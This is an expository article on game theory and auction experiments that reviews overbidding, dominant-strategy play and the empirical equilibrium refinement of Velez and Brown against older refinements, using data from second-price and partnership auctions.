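Spite probably does not explain all overbidding. In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) studied two-person auctions in which bidders could get noisy signals about their opponent's value, either free or for a price. Large overbids were more likely when bidders thought their opponent's value was much higher than their own, as the spite hypothesis predicts. Small and medium overbids were more likely when bidders thought the two values were similar. Cooper and Fang attribute the small and medium overbids to a modified form of the joy of winning.

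*Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) offers another explanation, that "optimistically irrational" bidders overestimate what a higher bid will bring. This fits Kagel and Levin's subjects well, since they added about a dollar without knowing anyone else's value. It doesn't explain why people who knew the leader's value so often bid exactly one token less.

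### How often people play a dominant strategy

Dominant strategies provide a simple test of payoff tracking. A dominant bid is at least as good as every other bid, so weak payoff monotonicity requires it to be at least as common as any other. If there are *n* possible bids, its probability must therefore be at least 1/*n*, its probability under uniform random choice.

In *Empirical strategy-proofness*, an earlier version of their paper on robust implementation, Velez and Brown (2020) compared this minimum with the results of ten studies, including studies of second-price auctions and of procedures for choosing public projects and assigning school places. All ten results were above the minimum. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000.

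Subjects often played the dominant strategy at rates far above chance. Under a stricter count that includes only bids exactly equal to the value, Andreoni and colleagues' students played it 68.2%, 57.5% and 51.2% of the time in the three conditions. Velez and Brown count 201 possible bids, so random choice would give 0.5%. Cooper and Fang's subjects played it 44.5% of the time, with about a million bids available.

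But this is a low standard when there are many possible bids. Kagel and Levin's five-person auctions meet it easily, since 27% of bids were within 5 cents of the bidder's value and random choice would put fewer than 0.4% there, yet two thirds of the bids were too high. Velez and Brown also mention an experiment by Masuda and colleagues in which telling subjects about the dominant strategy raised the share of truthful bids from 20% to 47%.

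Velez and Brown compared the average payoffs of the strategies people played with those of the strategies nobody played. The played strategies earned more in every case they could check, including all three of Andreoni and colleagues' conditions. This held after they excluded every decision in which someone had chosen a dominant strategy, so people who missed the best strategy still tended to avoid bad ones. As in the partnership auctions, though, subjects can pass this test just by avoiding very bad bids. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, nobody had a value above 100, but about half of the 201 possible bids were above that.

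The overall tendency to choose better strategies is therefore compatible with the violation just below the leader's value.

### How payoff tracking can lower the price

The dominant bid must be common, but people may also make other bids. An example in the 2026 version of Velez and Brown's paper has two bidders with known values of 3 and 2, who can each bid 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a coin toss decides ties. If the higher-value bidder bids 3, the lower-value bidder loses and earns nothing by bidding either 1 or 2, but that bid sets the price the winner pays.

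The following frequencies are close to an equilibrium and satisfy weak payoff monotonicity:

| Bid | Higher-value bidder's frequency | Expected payoff | Lower-value bidder's frequency | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 49% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.23 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.48 | 1% | −0.48 |

The lower-value bidder has a reason to bid 2 rather than 1 only because the higher-value bidder bids 1 one time in a hundred. As the higher-value bidder's mistakes become rarer, the payoff difference between the two bids shrinks toward zero. The frequencies can then approach an equilibrium in which the higher-value bidder always bids 3 and the lower-value bidder bids 1 and 2 equally often. The average price in that equilibrium is 1.5, a quarter less than the 2 that truthful bidding would bring.

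Empirical equilibrium allows any average price from 1.5 to 2. The average can't fall below 1.5 because 2 is the lower-value bidder's dominant bid, so this bidder must bid 2 at least as often as 1. Nash equilibrium alone would allow this bidder to bid 1 every time, while a refinement that discards dominated bids allows only an average price of 2.

Prices can also be too high. Suppose the values are 4 and 1 and bids can range from 1 to 4. The lower-value bidder can bid 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability while the higher-value bidder bids 4. The average price is then 2, whereas truthful bidding would give a price of 1.

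Payoff-tracking bidders cannot approach an equilibrium in which the bidder with the lower value regularly wins. Suppose the stronger bidder values the item at 80 and the weaker bidder values it at 60. The weaker bidder can safely bid 100 only if the stronger one almost never bids 80. But 80 is the stronger bidder's dominant strategy, so a payoff-tracking bidder must bid it with at least some minimum probability. Each time that happened, a weaker bidder who bid 100 would pay 80 for an item worth 60 to them and lose 20.

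Velez and Brown argue that the pricing problem arises because losers can change the outcome without affecting their own payoffs. Some other rules with dominant strategies don't allow this. Suppose two people each own a house and trade only if both ask for the other's. If both want to trade, they face the same choice as the players in Myerson's game with actions A and B. Both refusing is a Nash equilibrium, but owners whose choices track payoffs cannot approach it, because asking for the other house is dominant.

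### When every set of rival values is possible

In theory, the pricing problem disappears if each bidder considers every combination of the other bidders' values possible. Velez and Brown prove that every empirical equilibrium of the second-price auction then gives the truthful outcome, in which the highest-value bidder wins and pays the second-highest value.

Suppose that each bidder's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and that neither knows the other's. Your value is 2 and you are considering a bid of 1. Your rival has a value of 1 a third of the time and then bids 1 at least a third of the time, because it is their dominant bid. You therefore face a bid of 1 at least one time in nine. In that case, a bid of 2 would earn you 1, while a bid of 1 would win only half the time and earn 0.5 on average. The lower bid costs you an average of at least 1/18 per auction.

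A bid of 3 also lowers your expected payoff, because a rival with a value of 3 sometimes bids 3, and you might then win the item for more than it is worth to you. Since bidders in a Nash equilibrium make only their best bids, you will always bid 2. The same argument applies to the other values.

In the example with known values, the cost of bidding 1 approached zero as the other bidder's mistakes disappeared. Here it never falls below 1/18, because a rival whose value is 1 still bids 1.

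Andreoni and colleagues' experiment includes both situations. In their first auction, a student had to consider every combination of rival values possible, while in the third they knew the exact combination. Velez and Brown's 2026 calculations from the original data compare the two:

| | Own value only | All values known |
|---|---|---|
| Bids exactly equal to value | 68% | 51% |
| Price exactly equal to the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
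| Average gap between the price and the second-highest value | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Same, last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |

The gaps are percentages of the average second-highest value, which was 56.5 tokens. As the theory suggests, practice almost eliminated the pricing errors when the students knew only their own values but hardly reduced them when they knew everyone's. In the last ten rounds, the gap was equal to about half a token in the first case and eight or nine tokens in the second.

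The comparison is meaningful because play was close to equilibrium in both conditions. In the second half of the experiment, about 95% of individual bids were best replies to the rest of the group's bids. When all values were known, many bids were best replies without being truthful, since a losing bidder could change the price without affecting their own payoff. Efficiency was also high, as a bidder with the highest value won 97.2% of the auctions with unknown values and 91.6% of those with known values in the last 25 rounds.

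The condition in which students knew one rival's value fits too. Someone who knows that a rival has a value of 80 can rule out some combinations, so the guarantee does not apply. Overbidding rates and the average price were between those in the other two conditions.

The theory explains where nontruthful prices can last better than it explains which prices will occur. When values are known, it allows prices that are too high or too low. The students' prices were too high on average, apparently because of spite, which is not part of the theory. Velez and Brown's guarantee for unknown values still holds under some spiteful bidding, because it requires only that people keep playing their dominant strategies some of the time and that their bids approach those that would earn them the most money given their rivals' bids. The bids of people who are willing to give up money to hurt a rival may never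 do so.

The theorem's guarantee also holds for any positive probability, even a one-in-a-million chance that your rival has a value of 1. With a chance that small, bidding 1 instead of 2 would cost you almost nothing. Velez and Brown expect that behavior would then have to be closer to equilibrium for the guarantee to apply to it, but they do not calculate how close.

Kagel and Levin's auctions show that the theorem's guarantee about prices depends on bidders getting close to equilibrium. Their subjects also knew only their own values, so the theorem rules out any equilibrium with nontruthful prices. Most of them overbid anyway. This is consistent with the theorem, because people who lose money on a quarter of their wins have not settled into an equilibrium. But a seller who relied on the guarantee would have been wrong about the price throughout the experiment.

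## Judging equilibrium refinements from bidding data

Nobody in the partnership experiment played a Nash equilibrium exactly, and Brown and Velez did not expect anyone to. Bids are noisy, so with enough data an experimenter could reject every exact equilibrium of almost any game. Data can still show that a refinement is wrong if a group's bids get closer and closer to best replies while the price settles at a level the refinement rules out.

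In the winner-bid auction with net values of 200 and 240, empirical equilibrium rules out prices above 106. Suppose a group paid about 115, and the higher-value bidder got the item 70% of the time. This would not contradict the theory, because such bids are far from any equilibrium. It would contradict the theory if the higher-value bidder then started getting the item 99% of the time and the price stayed at 115.

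A test therefore needs evidence that bids were moving toward equilibrium, as well as data on prices. In the experiment, the share of auctions with an efficient outcome and a price in the Nash range rose by about 0.7 percentage points per period while the values stayed the same, or about 13 points over 20 periods. The payoff gaps between the two roles persisted during this time, and Brown and Velez write that they may have grown.

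### What the older refinements predict

In an undominated equilibrium, nobody makes a weakly dominated bid. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) supposes that everyone makes every possible bid with at least a tiny probability, if only by mistake. An equilibrium is perfect if its bids are still best replies to some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds that people take more care to avoid mistakes that reduce their payoff more, so a worse bid must become vanishingly rare compared with a better one. In a variant, the "profect" equilibrium of Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis (2021), worse mistakes are less likely but not infinitely less likely, as *S Equilibrium* explains.

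With net values of 200 and 240, the three older refinements all lead to a price of 100 in the winner-bid auction and 120 in the loser-bid auction. In the winner-bid auction, a lower-value bidder who responds optimally to the other owner's slips never bids more than 100, so a higher price cannot be sustained.

| Theory | Winner-bid price | Average-bid price | Loser-bid price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100 to 120 | 100 to 120 | 100 to 120 |
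| Undominated, perfect or proper equilibrium | 100 | 100 to 120 | 120 |
| Empirical equilibrium | 100 to 106 | 100 to 120 | 114 to 120 |

Refinements that discard dominated bids predict a bias in the same direction as empirical equilibrium does, but a stronger one. The bias had the same direction in all eight winner-bid and loser-bid sessions, which is evidence against relying on Nash equilibrium alone. Nash equilibrium allows low prices in one auction and high prices in the other, but it does not explain why every session showed this pattern. The direction of the bias alone does not favor payoff tracking over Selten's or Myerson's approach.

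### How the refinements treat mistakes

Perfect equilibrium rules out any bid that is not a best reply to the other bidder's occasional mistakes, however small the expected loss. Payoff tracking only requires that such a bid be no more common than bids with higher expected payoffs. It therefore allows a lower-value bidder to keep bidding 106 occasionally, since the expected loss from doing so approaches zero as the other bidder's mistakes become rarer.

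*The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2023) illustrates the difference with a game adapted from Myerson. Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. If neither chooses 3, each receives $1 when both choose 1 and nothing otherwise. If either chooses 3, each loses $7, plus a further amount *c* if the other player chose 1.

It is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose 2. Someone who switches to 1 gains $1 if the other player slips to 1 and loses an extra *c* if the other player slips to 3. The refinements disagree about how common these slips can be:

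- Perfect equilibrium accepts the outcome for any positive *c*, because slips to 3 can be as common as necessary. Undominated equilibrium accepts it too.
- Proper equilibrium always rejects it. Choosing 3 loses about $7, so slips to 3 must be vanishingly rare compared with slips to 1.
- Empirical equilibrium requires only that slips to 3 be no more common than slips to 1. If *c* is one cent, choosing 1 is then better than choosing 2, and the outcome fails. If *c* is $100,000, slips to 3 can be rare and still frighten people away from choosing 1, so the outcome survives.

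The theoretical cutoff is *c* = $1. Velez and Brown do not expect behavior to change abruptly there, but they find it reasonable that the outcome matters only when *c* is large. An experiment that varied *c* would distinguish the theories better than the direction of a bias can, because *c* plays no role in any of the three older refinements.

Empirical equilibrium is sometimes stricter than proper equilibrium. In a game where every action always pays the same, any behavior is a proper equilibrium, but only uniform random play is an empirical equilibrium.

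### Where in the range prices settled

The partnership sessions with an equity surplus of 20 are of little use for distinguishing between the refinements, because nearly all the average price-setting bids lay outside the Nash range.

With a surplus of 100, the higher-value bidder's average bid in the winner-bid auction was 15 to 29 points above the price that undominated equilibrium predicts. In the loser-bid auction, the lower-value bidder's average bid was 10 and 6 points inside the range in two settings and 3 points outside it in the third. Velez and Brown conclude that the biases are real but less extreme than undominated equilibrium implies. Most of the support for this conclusion comes from the winner-bid auction.

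Brown and Velez use the winner-bid session with net values of 20 and 220 as their main example. It had the highest efficiency of all, 92%, which means the two roles' bids overlapped least. The Nash range runs from 10 to 110. If nobody made dominated bids, the price would be 10 and no lower-value bidder would bid more than that. In the session, the higher-value bidders bid 30 on average and the lower-value bidders about 12, so some lower-value bidders must have bid more than 10.

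### Holding out for a better price

Brown and Velez argue that these dominated bids make sense. A lower-value bidder who always makes the safe bid of 10 encourages the other owner to bid 10 too, and then gets none of the surplus. Bidding somewhat more is the only way to support a better price, and it carries little risk.

Suppose the lower-value bidder bids 15 and the higher-value bidder bids 12. The lower-value bidder buys an item worth 20 for 15 and keeps 5, but would have received 12 by bidding 10, a loss of 7 points. The higher-value bidder receives 15, but would have been left with 205 by bidding 15, a loss of 190. The higher-value bidder therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid this outcome, and the more careful they are, the safer it is for the lower-value bidder to bid 15.

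The threat also doesn't have to be frequent. A higher-value bidder who cuts a bid from 30 to 10 saves 20 points when the other bid is 10 or less. If the other bid is higher, say 20, they receive 20 points instead of keeping 190, a loss of 170. Cutting the bid is therefore a mistake if it gets them outbid more than about 11% of the time.

The argument is less convincing as a description of what the students were trying to do. A losing bid does not affect the price in the current auction, so holding out helps a bidder only if it makes higher-value bidders more cautious later. Partners changed at random every period, so most of that benefit would have gone to other people. The students also had the higher value about half the time, and would then have had to pay the higher price themselves. An owner in a real divorce, who faces one person and keeps one role, would have a better reason to hold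 out.

### Noise around the extreme equilibrium

Perhaps the lower-value bidders meant to bid 10 but often missed. Since bids cannot be negative, a bid can fall at most 10 points below that target, but it can land much further above it. Such errors would raise the average bid above 10, and a higher-value bidder who expected them would bid more than 10 to guard against them.

A rough calculation shows how much insurance would be worthwhile. It assumes that the other owner's bids follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Brown and Velez report for each setting. The table gives the bid with the highest expected payoff for the bidder whose bid should set the price.

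| Auction | Net values (session type) | Price without dominated bids | Best bid against the bell curve | Actual average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-bid | 20 and 220 (1) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Winner-bid | 200 and 400 (2) | 100 | 134 | 129 |
| Winner-bid | 200 and 400 (3) | 100 | 120 | 115 |
| Loser-bid | 20 and 220 (1) | 110 | 85 | 100 |
| Loser-bid | 200 and 400 (2) | 200 | 187 | 194 |
| Loser-bid | 200 and 400 (3) | 200 | 201 | 203 |

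Real bids cluster at round numbers, so the exact figures mean little, but they are close enough to suggest that the price-setting bidders were responding sensibly to the spread of the other side's bids. The calculation also reproduces the strange prices in the sessions with values of 200 and 240, giving best bids of 94 and 95 in the winner-bid auction, where the averages were 90 and 89, and of 139 and 136 in the loser-bid auction, where the averages were 135 and 140. When the surplus is small, a bidder gives up little by losing the item, so gambling on a price outside the range is worthwhile.

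A price of 30 is therefore a good reply to the lower-value bidders' spread, whether they were holding out or making mistakes. The two accounts differ about later prices, which should drift down toward 10 if the dominated bids are mistakes that people learn to avoid, but can stay where they are if those bids persist because they cost almost nothing. Learning to avoid them would be slow in any case because each one costs so little. If one higher-value bidder in 20 bids below 15, and those bids average 12, a bid of 15 costs 0.35 points on average, or about a tenth of a cent after allowing for the chance that the period counts for payment.

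The bids themselves could show whether people held out more than payoff tracking allows. For a lower-value bidder in this session, bidding 5 never does worse than bidding 15, and bidding 0 never does worse than bidding 20. Payoff tracking therefore requires 5 to be at least as common as 15, and 0 at least as common as 20. The numbers in each pair are about equally round, so a preference for round numbers should not distort the comparison much. If a group deliberately held out by bidding 15 more often than 5 and 20 more often than 0, it would violate weak payoff monotonicity, even if the resulting price was one that empirical equilibrium allows.

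### The dispute over discarding dominated bids

Nearly every refinement since Selten's has included admissibility, the rule against dominated behavior. The rule is appealing because there seems to be no reason to choose an action when another never does worse. It also helps people who design institutions, because many goals that are impossible to guarantee in every Nash equilibrium are easy to guarantee in every undominated one, as Thomas Palfrey, Sanjay Srivastava and Matthew Jackson proved in the early 1990s. Velez and Brown think it is too pessimistic to consider every Nash equilibrium and too optimistic to consider only the undominated ones.

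*Empirical Equilibrium* cites three earlier papers that questioned admissibility. John Nachbar (1990) and Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer (1992) found that dominated behavior can survive when people update their strategies by simple rules. Larry Samuelson (1992) showed that assumptions about what players know and believe do not support admissibility in every game. Some earlier refinements allowed dominated behavior, but nobody used them in applications.

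The laboratory evidence is more damaging to admissibility than these theoretical doubts. People keep making dominated bids in second-price auctions, and field data on high-stakes choices of schools and careers also show dominated behavior. Brown and Velez also cite a 2016 book on QRE in which Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey describe several games where the logit QRE approaches a dominated equilibrium and predicts behavior better than perfect equilibrium does.

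Admissibility could still predict where bidding eventually settles if the experiments stopped too early to show it. This is plausible for the partnership auctions, where mistakes cost bidders almost nothing and 20 or 40 periods may not be enough to correct them. It is less plausible for the second-price auction, where practice almost eliminated pricing errors when bidders knew only their own values but left most of them when bidders knew everyone's values. Removing dominated bids predicts the truthful price in both cases.

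Brown and Velez imagine a lawsuit that depends on this dispute. An arbitrator uses the winner-bid auction in a society where one legally protected group tends to value the items less, and members of that group sue for discrimination. If the plaintiffs rely on Nash equilibrium, the arbitrator can point to all the equilibria without a bias. If they rely on perfect equilibrium, the arbitrator can point to decades of experiments with dominated bids, including the session with values of 20 and 220. If they rely on payoff tracking, the arbitrator has to deny that people tend to choose what pays them more. The arbitrator would have another defense that Brown and Velez do not discuss. The argument from payoff tracking applies only when bids are close to equilibrium, and the plaintiffs would have to show that they are.

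### Other explanations of the bias

People may bring habits from ordinary auctions into the laboratory. In a first-price auction they learn to bid less than an item is worth to them, and in a second-price auction they learn to bid about what it is worth or more. In the partnership auctions, these habits would produce low winner-bid prices and high loser-bid prices, the same bias that payoff tracking predicts.

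But the bids clearly depended on the other owner's value, which would not happen if people were following a habit based only on their own value. In the winner-bid auction, higher-value bidders with a net value of 220 bid 30 on average when the other owner's value was 20, while those with a value of 240 bid about 90 when it was 200. In the type 1 loser-bid session, the same people, as lower-value bidders with a value of 20, bid 33 on average when the other owner's value was 60 and 100 when it was 220. Habits may have helped people understand the auctions, but people were not bidding a fixed share of their own values.

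Risk aversion works against the bias, at least for the bidder who sets the price. A cautious higher-value bidder in the winner-bid auction bids more to make sure of winning, which raises the price. A cautious lower-value bidder in the loser-bid auction bids less to avoid having to buy, which lowers it. In the extreme case, both owners bid half their values, which reverses the bias. The averages in the table above also differ from the risk-neutral best bids in the opposite direction from what risk aversion predicts. Winner-bid averages were at or slightly below the best bid, and loser-bid averages were above it. However, caution could strengthen the bias indirectly. If lower-value bidders in the winner-bid auction bid less to be safe, the other owner can safely bid less too.

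Level-k reasoning is a more serious competing explanation. A level-1 bidder expects random bids, so in the winner-bid auction a level-1 bidder with the higher value would bid a third of their net value. In the loser-bid auction, the level-1 bid also depends on the highest allowed bid.

| Net values | Level-1 higher-value bidder, winner-bid | Actual averages | Level-1 lower-value bidder, loser-bid | Actual averages |
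|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | 20 | 16 | 60 | 33 |
| 20 and 220 | 73 | 30 | 114 | 100 |
| 200 and 240 | 80 | 90 and 89 | 164 | 135 and 140 |
| 200 and 400 | 133 | 129 and 115 | 217 | 194 and 203 |

With level-1 bidders, prices would be lower in the winner-bid auction than in the loser-bid auction under all four pairs of values. With values of 200 and 240, their bids would fall outside the Nash range, as the students' did. But level-1 bidding does not always favor the higher-value bidder in the winner-bid auction. With values of 20 and 60, a price of 20 would split the surplus evenly, and with values of 20 and 220, a price of 73 would give the lower-value bidder 63 of the 100 points. In the experiment, higher-value bidders did better in both settings, and in the second their bids averaged only 30. Adding level-2 bidders, who expect a level-1 opponent to bid 6 and therefore bid 6 too,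 could bring the average down to 30, but the mixed group's bids would have a standard deviation of about 32 points, compared with 14.5 in the session. Level-k is also mainly a theory of how people play an unfamiliar game, and the payoff gaps did not disappear as the students gained experience. Using only the first few periods would be a fairer test of the theory.

A logit QRE with a moderate λ also produces the bias. It is an alternative to the refinement as an explanation, but it is consistent with payoff tracking because it satisfies weak payoff monotonicity. When λ is small, each bidder responds weakly to an opponent who bids almost at random, so bids shift down in the winner-bid auction and up in the loser-bid auction. This shift begins well before bids are close to equilibrium and doesn't depend on which equilibria they would approach in the limit. Most of the evidence from the partnership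 experiment is of this kind, so it supports a theory of noisy responses to payoffs more directly than a claim about the limit.

A poor logit fit would not refute payoff tracking either. Suppose three actions pay 0, 1 and 10. Someone who chooses them 20%, 38% and 42% of the time satisfies payoff monotonicity, but a logit model never gives the middle action a share above one third when its payoff is closer to the worst than to the best. Velez and Brown prove more generally that whenever some player has at least three actions, there is a game with an empirical equilibrium that no payoff-monotone model of additive random errors can approximate. *Empirical Equilibrium* notes that behavior can therefore move toward best replies without any rise in the estimated λ. When experimenters repeat a game many times, λ usually rises, but not always.

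### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium (2021) starts from a similar regularity but uses it to describe choices and beliefs together. In the theory, people choose better actions more often, and their beliefs about others can be wrong as long as those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the true payoffs do. It predicts sets of choices and beliefs instead of single points.

M equilibrium does not narrow down the Nash equilibria the way empirical equilibrium does. It requires a player to choose two actions with different frequencies if their payoffs differ, while weak payoff monotonicity requires the converse, that the payoffs differ if the frequencies do. In Myerson's game with actions A and B, both actions pay nothing when the other player chooses B. Velez and Brown note that always choosing B is therefore compatible with M equilibrium. Weak payoff monotonicity rules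 it out because the player treats two equally good actions differently. Goeree and Louis also define a refinement based on their theory, but it discards dominated behavior.

M equilibrium has the advantage of allowing mistaken beliefs, which mattered in several of the common-value auctions. The guesses that students could enter in the partnership experiment would be a poor measure of their beliefs, because the students earned nothing for guessing accurately.

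### How close behavior has to be

*The refinement of Nash equilibrium based on equilibrium models of imperfectly rational behavior* (Velez and Brown, *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2026) lays the foundations of the refinement, names it APME and compares it with others. A second paper, *A statistical theory of implementation*, was still in preparation in November 2026. According to *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, it will offer a quantitative theory of how close behavior must be to equilibrium, so that experimenters can test the predictions.

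The partnership auctions show why such a theory would be useful. With values of 200 and 240, empirical equilibrium rules out a winner-bid price of 115. Suppose the higher-value bidder bids 115 and the lower-value bidder makes every bid from 56 to 115 equally often, which is the strongest support for that price consistent with payoff tracking. The higher-value bidder earns 125 points but could earn about 132 on average by bidding 98. The 7-point loss is more than a third of the equity surplus, but it was worth less than two cents in the experiment. If bidders do not notice losses of this size, we cannot rely on the refinement to predict that the price will fall.

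Velez and Brown also leave open whether people who learn in a payoff-monotone way will approach an equilibrium. The refinement identifies which equilibria they could reach, but not how many rounds it would take. An arbitrator would want to know this because most divorcing couples hold only one auction.
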